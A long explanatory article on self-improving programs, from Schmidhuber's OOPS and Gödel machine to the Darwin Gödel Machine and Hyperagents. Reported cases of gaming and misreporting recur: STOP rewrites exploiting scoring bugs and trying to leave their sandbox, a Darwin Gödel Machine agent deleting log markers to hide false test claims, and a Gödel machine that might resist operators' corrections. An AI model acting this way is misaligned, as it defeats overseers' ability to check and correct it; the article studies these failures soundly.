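OOPS solved each of the second to fifth tasks by adding instructions to its previous program, which became long and clumsy. At n = 6, the half of the search that tried new programs found a solution sooner, a recursive program of only five instructions. The last day of the experiment involved almost no searching, because OOPS already had its general Hanoi program and was mostly carrying out the moves.

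### Where the speed-up came from

The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probability of every instruction in the five-instruction solution for ones and twos. The other seven define the recursive Hanoi procedure, and the four of these that set up the recursion also appear in the earlier solution.

Schmidhuber calculates that the whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^−11. Without the first three instructions, the other seven would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^−14, or about 9 × 10^−14 if all 73 instructions had been equally likely. The earlier solution therefore made the search 1,000 to 2,000 times as fast. Schmidhuber puts the speedup at "a factor of 1000 or so", the difference between a few days and several years. This is equivalent to shortening the program's description by about 10 bits.

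By his figures, raising the probabilities of the four recursion instructions gained almost 22 bits. OOPS used about eight of those bits on the three instructions that raised the probabilities, and lost another two because the remaining instructions became less likely. The net saving was 11 bits, or a factor of about 2,000, which is the upper end of the range.

### What Schmidhuber supplied

The result depended heavily on the order of the tasks. Schmidhuber chose the ones and twos task to teach the system something about recursion, and without it OOPS couldn't solve Hanoi with more than three disks within a week. OOPS can't invent easier practice tasks for itself, and Schmidhuber warns that a badly chosen series can take longer than going straight to the final task.

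He also supplied much of the recursion. Three of the instructions were small programs he wrote for building procedures that call themselves on ever smaller problems and stop at zero. For Hanoi, he added instructions to move a disk and to swap the roles of the pegs. OOPS still had to combine these correctly, but it didn't have to work out how to build a recursive procedure from simple arithmetic.

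OOPS needed help even to use its earlier experience. Before the Hanoi tasks, Schmidhuber raised the probabilities of six instructions by hand, including all three that OOPS later used to refer back to its old solution. If all 73 instructions had started equally likely, his formulas would give the ten-instruction program a probability of about 2.5 × 10^−17, making it about 3,600 times less likely than the seven Hanoi instructions alone. Reusing the old solution in this way would then have been slower than ignoring it.

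Schmidhuber acknowledges that a different starting point can change the results dramatically. With hindsight, he notes, one could remove every instruction that the Hanoi procedure doesn't use and make the rest equally likely. By his figures, the procedure would then be about 13 million times as likely as when all 73 instructions are equally likely. A designer who knows the answer could thus contribute nearly 24 bits, compared with the 10 bits that OOPS got from experience. He presents the experiment as an illustration of how the method works, and it does show a program using one solution to speed up the search for another.

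### One gain, not a series

OOPS solved 60 tasks but found only two general programs, and it solved 51 of the tasks by rerunning one of them. Schmidhuber reports that the search for the first general program did not benefit at all from earlier solutions. The search for the second benefited from the first, and the experiment ended there. For the gain to compound, a third discovery would have had to benefit from the second, preferably by more than 10 bits.

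This might not continue, for two reasons. First, the changed probabilities last only as long as the program that made them, unless a later program extends it. Second, the useful solution becomes harder to pick out as the store of solutions grows. Choosing one program out of two takes a single bit, but choosing one out of 1,000 takes about 10, as many as OOPS saved on Hanoi. Schmidhuber expects later stored programs to contain knowledge about how to find and use earlier ones, which might keep this number down, but the experiment was too short to test that.

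OOPS is also limited in how much it can add to its earlier solutions at once. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the limits set by physics, could in a minute find a solution that needed 200 bits beyond what OOPS had already stored and ran for 10^20 steps. Another 100 bits would put the solution out of reach for centuries. Someone therefore has to give a system like OOPS a series of problems in which each solution adds only a little to the previous one.

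### Freedom without a measure, and a measure without much freedom

Eurisko could edit its heuristics, the slots that described them and, less successfully, the code that ran them. It had no reliable test of whether an edit was an improvement. OOPS has an exact test for each task, and none of its 73 instructions can alter that test, so a program would gain nothing by crediting itself as H59 did. But the equal division of time, the doubling limits and the rule for storing solutions never change, so OOPS can rewrite its search only inside a program that this fixed procedure is already testing.

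The need for an exact test also limits where OOPS can work, as does the need to undo everything a failed program did, which is easy for a simulated robot arm but often impossible for a real one. Nobody could have given Eurisko an exact test for a good heuristic or an interesting circuit. In circuit design, Lenat relied on people and rough criteria, and about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. OOPS went through 94 billion beginnings of programs in its four days. The problems are too different for a direct comparison, but Eurisko's candidates already reflected much human knowledge about which designs were plausible.

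Schmidhuber's next design, the Gödel machine, could also replace the part that OOPS keeps fixed, but only if it first proved that the change was worthwhile.

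## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how statements in a formal system can refer to themselves. The machine likewise proves statements about its own code.

Universal search and OOPS test a candidate by running it. That works for a puzzle, but not for a robot that has to do well over its whole life, because a single test would take its whole life. The Gödel machine replaces such tests with proofs about what would happen.

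### A solver, a searcher and a set of axioms

The machine divides its time between two programs. The solver does the useful work, such as controlling the robot, and can be any existing method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for improvements to either program. It starts from axioms, statements that it may use without proving them, which describe:

- the hardware (for example, the number that marks the current instruction goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere)
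- the environment, or whatever the designers know about how the world responds to the machine's actions, including probabilities
- the machine's own starting code
- the utility function, which measures success, typically as the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, taking the cost of computing into account.

The searcher also has the usual rules of logic, arithmetic and probability. The axioms can include the machine's own code without circularity, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

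Hutter's method writes out proofs in order of length, whereas Schmidhuber's searcher runs programs that generate proofs. He calls these programs proof techniques, and the searcher divides time between them much as Levin's method does. A short technique can generate a very long proof. A technique can add a line to a proof only by using an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording a value it has read from the machine's memory, so it can't add an invalid step. Reading values from memory is useful because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to establish its output.

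The searcher looks for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. This states that switching to a particular new program at a particular moment has higher expected utility than keeping the present software, which would continue to search for other rewrites. The theorem has to specify a moment because checking and switching take time. When the machine has a proof, it checks that the moment hasn't passed, waits for it, and hands control to the new program. That program may overwrite everything except a few areas of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

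### Replacing a slow subroutine

One of Schmidhuber's examples is a rewrite that makes a subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast. Suppose the machine runs a billion steps a second for ten years and spends 40% of its search time on a routine for comparing lines of a proof. Another routine could give the same results in half the time, and installing it would take a few thousand steps. To justify the change, the machine only has to prove that its expected utility is higher with the new routine than with the old one, without calculating either value. Schmidhuber thinks this may be easy when switching takes so little time compared with the machine's lifetime.

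This rewrite cuts a search from 100 seconds to 80, so the machine finds the next proof sooner and the fourth premise holds for one step. Doubling the speed of the same routine again would cut the search only to 70 seconds. As with the optimising compiler, the gains from one kind of change soon shrink.

Finding the proof may take far longer than installing the routine. Suppose the language for proof techniques has 64 equally likely instructions, and the right technique takes 10,000 steps to run. If it's six instructions long, its probability is about one in 69 billion, and the search takes about eight days. If it's ten instructions long, the search takes about 365,000 years. The faster routine would cut the eight-day search to a little over six days, but one more instruction in the next technique would make that search 64 times as long. Schmidhuber suggests using OOPS to reuse successful techniques.

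Time already spent searching doesn't count against a rewrite, because the utility function depends only on the future. After nine years of search, the machine could still adopt a change that yields a net gain in the tenth. But its designers have to decide at the start how much of the running time goes to the searcher. If they give it half and it never finds a proof, the solver will have run at half speed for ten years.

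### What the optimality theorem guarantees

A system that accepts the first improvement it finds may block a better one. Schmidhuber argues that the Gödel machine avoids this, and proves that every rewrite it adopts is "globally optimal". Suppose one rewrite would raise the machine's reward by 5% but prevent it from adopting another that it would find next week and that would double the reward. Waiting is then worth more than switching, so the target theorem is false, and the machine can't prove it if its axioms are true. The comparison between switching and waiting also covers all later rewrites that the present one makes possible or rules out, so the machine needs no separate program for improving its improver.

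A rewrite is "optimal" here if making it is better than waiting for this searcher to find something else. A far better program might exist, but the axioms might be too weak to prove its value, or the searcher might take too long to reach it. The guarantee also depends on the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms misdescribe the hardware, the proofs may not hold for the actual machine.

The theorem doesn't specify when the first rewrite will happen. The initial searcher has a time bound like Levin's, with the same enormous constant, and some machines will never find a proof. A lecture published by Serious Science, *Gödel Machine*, presents the design as, in a certain sense, a formal version of Good's remarks about an intelligence explosion, but the design formalises only the self-improvement, not its speed. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* claims that its own scheme for introspective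 self-improvement is equivalent to the Gödel machine and has the same optimality guarantee. If so, that guarantee also leaves open when the first rewrite will happen, or whether it will happen at all.

### Improvements that nobody can prove

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore ignore some useful rewrites because it can't prove that they are useful. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because in such cases "humans cannot do much either".

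People adopt changes without proofs, though. When Real and colleagues evolved learning algorithms, they found a new way to set the size of each adjustment but couldn't explain why it helped. An engineer could still use it because it scored well.

Schmidhuber could answer that the machine could do the same. Its axioms include probability theory, so it could try the new method, record the scores and prove that adopting it has the higher expected utility given those scores. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) agree in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that uncertainty is no obstacle in principle, but they think it is difficult in practice to obtain a suitable model and a proof for changes to a complex learning system. An engineer doesn't have such a model either, but can rely on judgement where the machine would have to do nothing. Schmidhuber's reply therefore holds only if good decisions require a proof,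 which is often not the case.

Schmidhuber expects that many small rewrites will be easy to prove. In one of his examples, a robot's fridge is empty at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. The robot can't work out the best route in time, but it can prove that leaving now is better than going hungry, and decide the details on the way. His expectation seems reasonable for a world whose rules the designers have already written down as axioms.

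Schmidhuber is less worried about Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding what programs do. The theorem concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life will meet only finitely many. That removes the objection in principle, but checking finitely many cases can still take longer than the machine's lifetime.

Readers also told Schmidhuber that computers couldn't prove difficult theorems without human help. He replied that important proofs already depended on automated search, such as the proof that four colours are enough for any map. But mathematicians had planned that proof and reduced the problem to a finite list of cases before a computer checked them. His other reply was that people struggle with difficult proofs too.

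Better tools may weaken this objection. Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard University, argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in program verification and language models makes self-modifying programs worth revisiting, provided that each modification comes with a proof. She wants to prove properties of the system, which is often a more modest aim than proving that a change will increase lifetime utility.

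### Why a machine can't simply trust its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which may approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They identified a problem they call the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose a machine is evaluating a successor with the same axioms and a slightly faster proof searcher. The machine can't prove that whatever follows from those axioms is true. So it can't use the natural argument for the successor, which is that the successor will act only on what it has proved, that whatever it proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be good. The designers relied on this argument when they built the first machine.

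The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a system can prove "if statement S has a proof in this system, then S is true", it can also prove S. This applies even to false statements such as "0 = 1", so a system that could prove in advance that all its proofs are correct could prove that 0 equals 1, and anything else as well. A consistent system can therefore prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only when it can already prove S, which does not help with the unknown proofs of a successor.

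*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works through the problem for a simple agent. The agent has a safe default action and a component that suggests other actions, and it follows a suggestion only if a valid proof shows that it is at least as good as the default. If the agent could assume that whatever its successor proves is true, it could justify building a successor of the same kind. An agent that reasons from the standard axioms of set theory can't assume this, so it can't justify even obviously safe rewrites by this argument.

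Adding the assumption as an extra axiom makes things worse. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants someone to press a button at any time. It can press the button now or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it does nothing, then next time it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it doesn't need to press it now. The agent reasons like this every time and never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that can't trust its successor presses the button straight away, so any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

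They argue that the Gödel machine faces the obstacle in two ways. First, it can't prove that a successor is reliable unless the successor has weaker axioms. Second, it has to compare each rewrite with carrying on as it is, but it can't rule out that its present axioms are inconsistent. Anything follows from inconsistent axioms, so a machine with such axioms might happen to "prove" that it should adopt the best possible program, and adopt it. As long as the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

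If they are right, the subroutine example is harder than it looks. The machine can prove that two routines give the same results, but to prove that a faster searcher is better, it also needs information about the rewrites the searcher will later make.

But "any rewrite" seems too strong. Schmidhuber describes a world where a machine gets the most reward by pressing a lever over and over. If the machine starts with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, every moment of delay loses reward that no later program can recover, whatever axioms that program uses. The machine can therefore prove that it should start pressing now, without trusting anyone's proofs. Such proofs are possible when the machine can put a limit on everything that might happen later, which is hardest to do for open-ended self-improvement.

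The obstacle also counts against Schmidhuber's claim that people could do no better. Mathematicians generally assume that the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, although the axioms can't prove this if it's true. A human engineer who shared this assumption could approve the faster searcher that the machine has to reject.

One partial solution is for each successor to use slightly weaker axioms than its predecessor, which can then prove them sound. But a machine that starts seven levels above the weakest axioms can justify only seven rewrites. Fallenstein also found an endless sequence of systems that can each prove the next one sound, though only for certain kinds of statement, such as that the AI does not destroy the world by any given time. If rewards are discounted, so that later ones count for less, the target theorem can take the required form, and an agent could then justify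 any number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

Another approach is to give up certainty, although an early system that used probabilities instead of proofs ran into almost the same procrastination paradox. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though he didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. They sketch basic results showing this for agents that maximise expected utility. The original Gödel machine doesn't avoid the obstacle this way, because it assigns probabilities to events in the world but still requires a proof before it rewrites itself.

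### Which goals survive

A Gödel machine evaluates every rewrite with its current utility function. It can replace that function only after proving that the replacement is better according to the current one. A new function that merely assigns enormous rewards would fail this test. Eurisko's rule H59 earned a high score by listing itself among the discoverers of good ideas, but a Gödel machine whose utility function rewarded the discoveries themselves would gain nothing from doing this.

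If its utility function counted names on the list, though, the trick would work. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward goes up by three whenever two particular input bits both equal 1. The machine could get this reward by doing its job or by tampering with the sensor that sends the bits. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments, which he calls uninteresting, a machine gets the most reward by endlessly stimulating its own pleasure centre, and might then delete most of its other software, including the proof searcher. Someone who had built the machine to do something else would call it a failure, even though its goal had not changed.

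A mistaken goal would be as stable as a good one. If the operators found an error in the utility function and tried to correct it, the machine would evaluate the correction using the faulty function. It might even find a proof that it should prevent the correction, unless the designers had managed to make accepting corrections part of the utility function.

The machine can also have good reason to change its goal. If someone offered it a large reward for adopting a different utility function, the change might be worthwhile under the old one. A typical utility function measures expected reward, so the machine can accept a rewrite with a small chance of disaster if the rewrite is good enough on average. Schmidhuber mentions that designers could use worst-case performance instead.

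An advantage of the design is that the machine checks the effects of a change before making it and doesn't drift towards new goals through small unexamined edits. This may be partly because the Löbian obstacle leaves it able to make very few edits.

### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, worked on building a Gödel machine. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber presented *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) at a conference, and Steunebrink described his later progress in an interview, MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He had built Sleight, a system in which running programs can inspect and change themselves, including their source code and the record of what they are currently doing. Sleight divides a program's work into tiny blocks and can interrupt it between any two, which gives the program about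 50 million chances a second to inspect itself on an ordinary desktop computer. A program can cripple itself but can't crash the underlying system.

Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved, but the Gödel machine was still unfinished. He was writing a formal description of how the system runs, for use inside the system, and said Löb's theorem might be an obstacle. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work. They normally reason about things that don't change, but this prover would be part of the running program it was reasoning about.

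He wasn't optimistic that someone could start an "ultimate algorithm" of this kind and wait for results. He thought people might have to raise AI systems more like children, with a lot of interaction and occasional tests and corrections. He was also working on a system of that kind, in case the first approach failed.

### Statistical tests instead of proofs

Recent systems mostly do without proofs. As *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) notes, the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark scores instead. But a new version can score higher by luck. If a system tests 40 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 87%.

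Wu and colleagues control this risk across the whole sequence of changes. They freeze the new version, then compare it with the current one on freshly drawn examples. The system adopts the new version only if the results would be very unlikely for a version that was no better. The designers set a total risk, such as 5%, and divide it between all the tests the system will ever run. The first test might get 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%.

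One version of the test works like a series of bets. The system starts with one imaginary coin and, before each comparison, bets part of its money that the new version will do better. If the new version is no better, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 40 coins is at most one in 40. So if a test is allowed a 2.5% risk of wrongly adopting a new version, the system adopts that version when its total reaches 40 coins. It can check the total at several points and stop early without weakening the guarantee.

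This guarantee is much weaker than Schmidhuber's. It covers one fixed measure of performance and doesn't compare a change with everything else the system might have found. It assumes that new examples come from the same source throughout, or that someone has justified another way of sampling them. No change may alter the evaluator, the test or the record of how much risk remains, whereas a Gödel machine could in principle rewrite its own proof searcher. Wu and colleagues add that their method can't repair a badly chosen objective and doesn't limit catastrophic losses.

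In one experiment, they applied the method to a program that estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into strips. Each proposal changed the number of strips, and success meant an accurate enough estimate. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals under each of several rules.

| Rule for adopting a change | Sequences with at least one non-improving change | Final success rate | Comparisons per sequence |
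|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a brief screening | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Also pass a test with a 5% risk each time | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Also pass a test with a share of a 5% total risk | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Proper testing improved the result by less than two percentage points and took about nine times as many comparisons as brief screening. Dividing the total risk had no advantage over the simpler 5% test. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate estimates, screening alone did as well as either test. In simulations with made-up effects, their method adopted fewer changes that didn't help than the 5% test did, but nearly all of those it avoided had no effect. It also rejected more of the useful changes and ended with lower performance in all four settings.

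They also tried the method on a small image-recognition network. The first proposed change, further training in smaller steps, raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points on 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the system adopted it. The next proposal had gained 0.43 points in development, but on fresh comparisons it corrected 401 of the current version's errors and introduced 405 new ones, so the system rejected it. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on a real network, but two decisions can't test a guarantee about long sequences of them. Wu and colleagues treat their earlier and longer learning experiments as exploratory, because the evidence for those changes didn't meet the standard they now set.

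*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses similar tests in a coding agent. The agent can modify the software around a language model and a small component that steers the model, but not the model itself. On 52 software problems, the full system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. With so few problems, chance could account for part of these gains, and the choice of model mattered more than the additions. Sengupta points out that the tests can only select among behaviours the fixed model already produces.

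Testing also takes more comparisons as a system improves. Suppose a change raises accuracy by one percentage point, and the designers want a 90% chance of recognising it. A formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simple test requires about 240,000 comparisons for the first change the system tests and about 370,000 for the tenth, because the tenth gets a smaller share of the risk. If the improvement is only half a point, both numbers quadruple. A self-rewriting system that found improvements at a steady rate could therefore adopt them more and more slowly.

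Wu and colleagues prove that the system will adopt only a finite number of changes, however long it runs, if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from any single test can be. To keep changing, it would need stronger evidence from each test, or a sound way to use the same evidence for several decisions. Resetting the 5% limit would let it adopt more changes, but the original limit would no longer cover its whole lifetime.

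## The Darwin Gödel Machine and other agents that edit their own code

Wu and colleagues gave up proofs but still limited the risk of adopting a useless change. The best-known systems that edit their own code have no such limit. A large language model proposes a change, and the system tests the new version on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with automatic scoring. Schmidhuber's machine would need a proof before adopting the change, but these systems rely on the score, and some also keep versions that score lower.

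Eurisko's edits to its own rules nearly always ruined them. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human-written code, so it tends to propose edits like a programmer's. In terms of universal search, this is a strong bias that lets a system find useful changes to long programs in dozens of attempts instead of billions.

### An improver applied to itself

A language model often does better when an ordinary program, called a scaffold, organises its work, for instance by asking for ten answers, testing them all and keeping the best. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a language model can improve a scaffold, because the scaffold is also code.

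The seed improver was a simple scaffold that took a program and a way of scoring it, prompted a language model for better versions, and returned the one with the highest score. It was then run on its own code to produce candidate improvers. Each candidate improved a program for a practice task several times, and its score was the average score of the resulting programs. The best candidate became the improver for the next round.

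In the practice task, a program receives labeled strings of ten bits and has to label new ones. The correct label depends on whether certain hidden positions contain an odd or even number of ones, but some of the labels the program receives are wrong. The model had no access to this task while it was rewriting the improver, so it couldn't build the solution into the code.

With GPT-4, the average score on fresh examples started at about 61% and rose over the first three rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average started at 65% and fell, and only three of 25 runs gained 3% or more. Scores fell more slowly with Mixtral, an open model, because most of its edits were harmless, such as better documentation.

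GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed randomly changing lines of a program. A short program for the practice task could still work afterward, but the improver's longer code often broke, and the damaged improver then had to write the next one. The same loop can therefore make a scaffold better or worse, depending on the model it uses.

Zelikman and colleagues also tested one of the improved improvers on five tasks that had not been used to develop it. It beat the seed improver on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a standard type of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. The most common strategy GPT-4 generated was to keep a list of the best attempts so far and build on those. Researchers published a similar scaffold only after GPT-4's training data ended, although the underlying search method is much older.

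Some rewrites exploited mistakes in the scoring. One program returned its predictions in an unexpected layout, and the scoring code calculated its accuracy as over 1,000%. Others ignored the limits on how often they could call the language model, and the improver kept them because they scored better. In 0.42% of 10,000 rewrites, GPT-4 also tried to run code outside its sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can do. Efficiency was typically cited in the model's comments as the reason, and a warning not to turn off the sandbox made no significant difference.

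### An archive of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model with tools for running commands and editing files, so it can work on a software project by itself. If the project is the agent's own code, the agent can rewrite itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this repeatedly and keeps an archive of every version that still works.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
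2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a problem that the parent failed to solve. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding problems, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents get a further 140.
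5. The new agent joins the archive if it works, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent is random but favours agents with high scores and few children. Each agent has a weight equal to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is the fraction of problems it solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. Its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. An agent that solves half the problems and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. An agent that solves 30% and has no children has a weight of about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker one. No agent's chance ever falls to zero.

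### What produced the gains

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of real problems that users reported in Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. The researchers also ran weakened versions of the system to find out which parts of its design mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
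|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made all the edits, so that improvements to the agent couldn't help with later edits, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Ordinary search with a fixed editor therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gain, and self-rewriting for at most the other 11 points. On Polyglot, the fixed editor accounts for 14 points and self-rewriting for at most 10. The archive made a bigger difference than self-rewriting. Without it, a single bad edit damages the agent that makes the next one, much as happened with GPT-3.5.

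The share of new agents that could still edit code is more direct evidence that the agents became better at editing themselves. It was 51.3% in the full system, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the edits.

These comparisons are imperfect because the full system used more resources than the weakened versions over the same number of iterations. Its run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each weakened version cost about $10,000. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests its result is fairly stable, but Zhang and colleagues give no such figure for the weakened versions.

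The Polyglot score of 38% is also probably inflated by luck, because it comes from the same problems that the system used to choose between agents. On the whole benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of problems, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, so the gain was about a third smaller than on the problems used for selection.

### Tools that programmers already had

The starting agent was deliberately simple. It could view only whole files, and to change one line it had to rewrite the entire file. One early edit let it view a range of lines. Another let it replace a particular piece of text, provided the text occurred exactly once in the file. The agent with this second edit became the ancestor of a large part of the archive.

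Later edits changed how the agent worked. One had the agent check whether its solution was empty or altered only the test files, and if so start again, making at most three attempts in total. Others had it produce several solutions, take earlier attempts into account, and ask a language model to choose the best.

The Darwin Gödel Machine roughly matched OpenHands, a coding agent designed by people, which solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench problems with the same language model. On Polyglot it did much better than Aider, an agent that its developers had tested against that benchmark for over a year. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether it would have kept improving in a longer run.

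They also put different language models into the starting agent and the best evolved agent, without any further editing.

| Benchmark | Language model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
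| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models. This holds on SWE-bench, but on Polyglot the evolved agent scored only about one point higher than the starting agent with either of the new models. Most of its edits there probably made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. The starting agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did slightly better than the evolved agent with o3-mini, so switching models raised the score more than 80 rounds of self-editing did.

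The agents' improvements partly carried over between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, nearly as much as the one that evolved on Polyglot itself. The gain was smaller for the Polyglot agent on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. An agent that evolved mainly on Python exercises also did well in other programming languages. These results are good evidence that the agents had not merely memorised answers, which was a risk because o1 had access to the benchmark's hidden tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues also looked through the edits and found no built-in solutions.

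### A perfect score for removing the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same system to try to produce agents that made fewer false claims about testing. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a test and that the test had passed, when it hadn't run anything.

The scoring code relied on markers that the agent's software added to the log whenever it ran a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. After 150 iterations, one agent had reached 1.67 out of 2 by reducing this fault. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits because it had removed the markers from the log, against its instructions. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the scoring code could no longer detect the fault, even though it remained.

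Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code after the rule H59 had claimed credit for other rules' discoveries. Zhang and colleagues had likewise put the scoring code out of the agents' reach and hidden it from them. They report that agents gamed the score more often when the scoring code was visible. But that code relied on a log written by software the agents could edit, so they could change the evidence it checked, and it wasn't really a fixed part of the system.

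They noticed the trick because they inspected the edits by hand and the archive recorded where each one came from. Noticing such tricks would be much harder with thousands of agents, or with edits that people couldn't easily follow.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents partly by their scores, on the assumption that an agent that is good at solving coding problems is also good at improving coding agents. This seems plausible, since both are programming. But a system that kept only improvements would have discarded two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, because the ancestors from iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents.

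Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and several others based the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) on this mismatch between an agent's own score and the quality of its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of self-editing agents, explains that the machine rates an agent by the combined performance of its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 45% of the problems and its three children solve 38%, 40% and 41%, while agent B solves 35% but its children solve 44%, 47% and 50%. A system that used only the agents' own scores would tend to edit A, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to edit B.

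The design also has a theoretical link to the original Gödel machine, which must compare each rewrite with everything that could follow from it. Wang et al.'s *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a system that knew the true long-term value of each agent's clade could simulate the Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate this value from the descendants it has already produced and tested, which is hard because a new agent has none.

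Testing descendants is expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate that running one agent on 60 SWE-bench problems cost about $350. About 41 of the 80 new agents in their main run were tested on that many problems, for a total of about $14,000, or roughly two-thirds of the whole budget. If testing costs this much, an agent that writes better edits can speed up only the cheaper part of the process.

Two papers from 2026 try to reduce this cost. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* scores edits before running them, but acknowledges that its search can keep a line of agents that the checker later rejects. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* has agents make several separate changes to the same parent, read the resulting code and combine the changes that fit together, without using test scores to decide what to keep. Both methods replace some testing with judgement,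 as Lenat did when he went through Eurisko's rules every morning. However, the judge may miss the same flaws as whatever wrote the edits.

### Editing the procedure for improvement

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a procedure generated each request for an improvement. Zhang and colleagues had written this procedure for coding agents, and the agents couldn't change it. The design also relied on the similarity between solving coding problems and editing an agent. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

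Jenny Zhang, who co-led that work, addressed both limits in a later project. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part of the system that does the tasks and the part that makes the edits into a single program. The editing part starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code, and it can change any of the program, including itself. The archive works much as before, and people still set the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents.

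In coding, the new system did about as well as its predecessor. Over five runs, its median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The more interesting results come from two other tasks, which the system worked on in the same run of 100 iterations. In one, agents predicted whether an AI conference had accepted or rejected a paper. In the other, they wrote reward functions, the rules that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. They practised by writing reward functions for walking forwards, and the final test was to write one that made the robot raise its body as high off the ground as possible.

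| Version | Paper decisions (correct) | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Editing part stays fixed | 0% | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 59% | 0.348 |
| Solution designed by people | 63% | 0.348 |

The starting agent's scores of 0% on paper decisions are misleading because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Random guesses in that format would have scored far more than 0%, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

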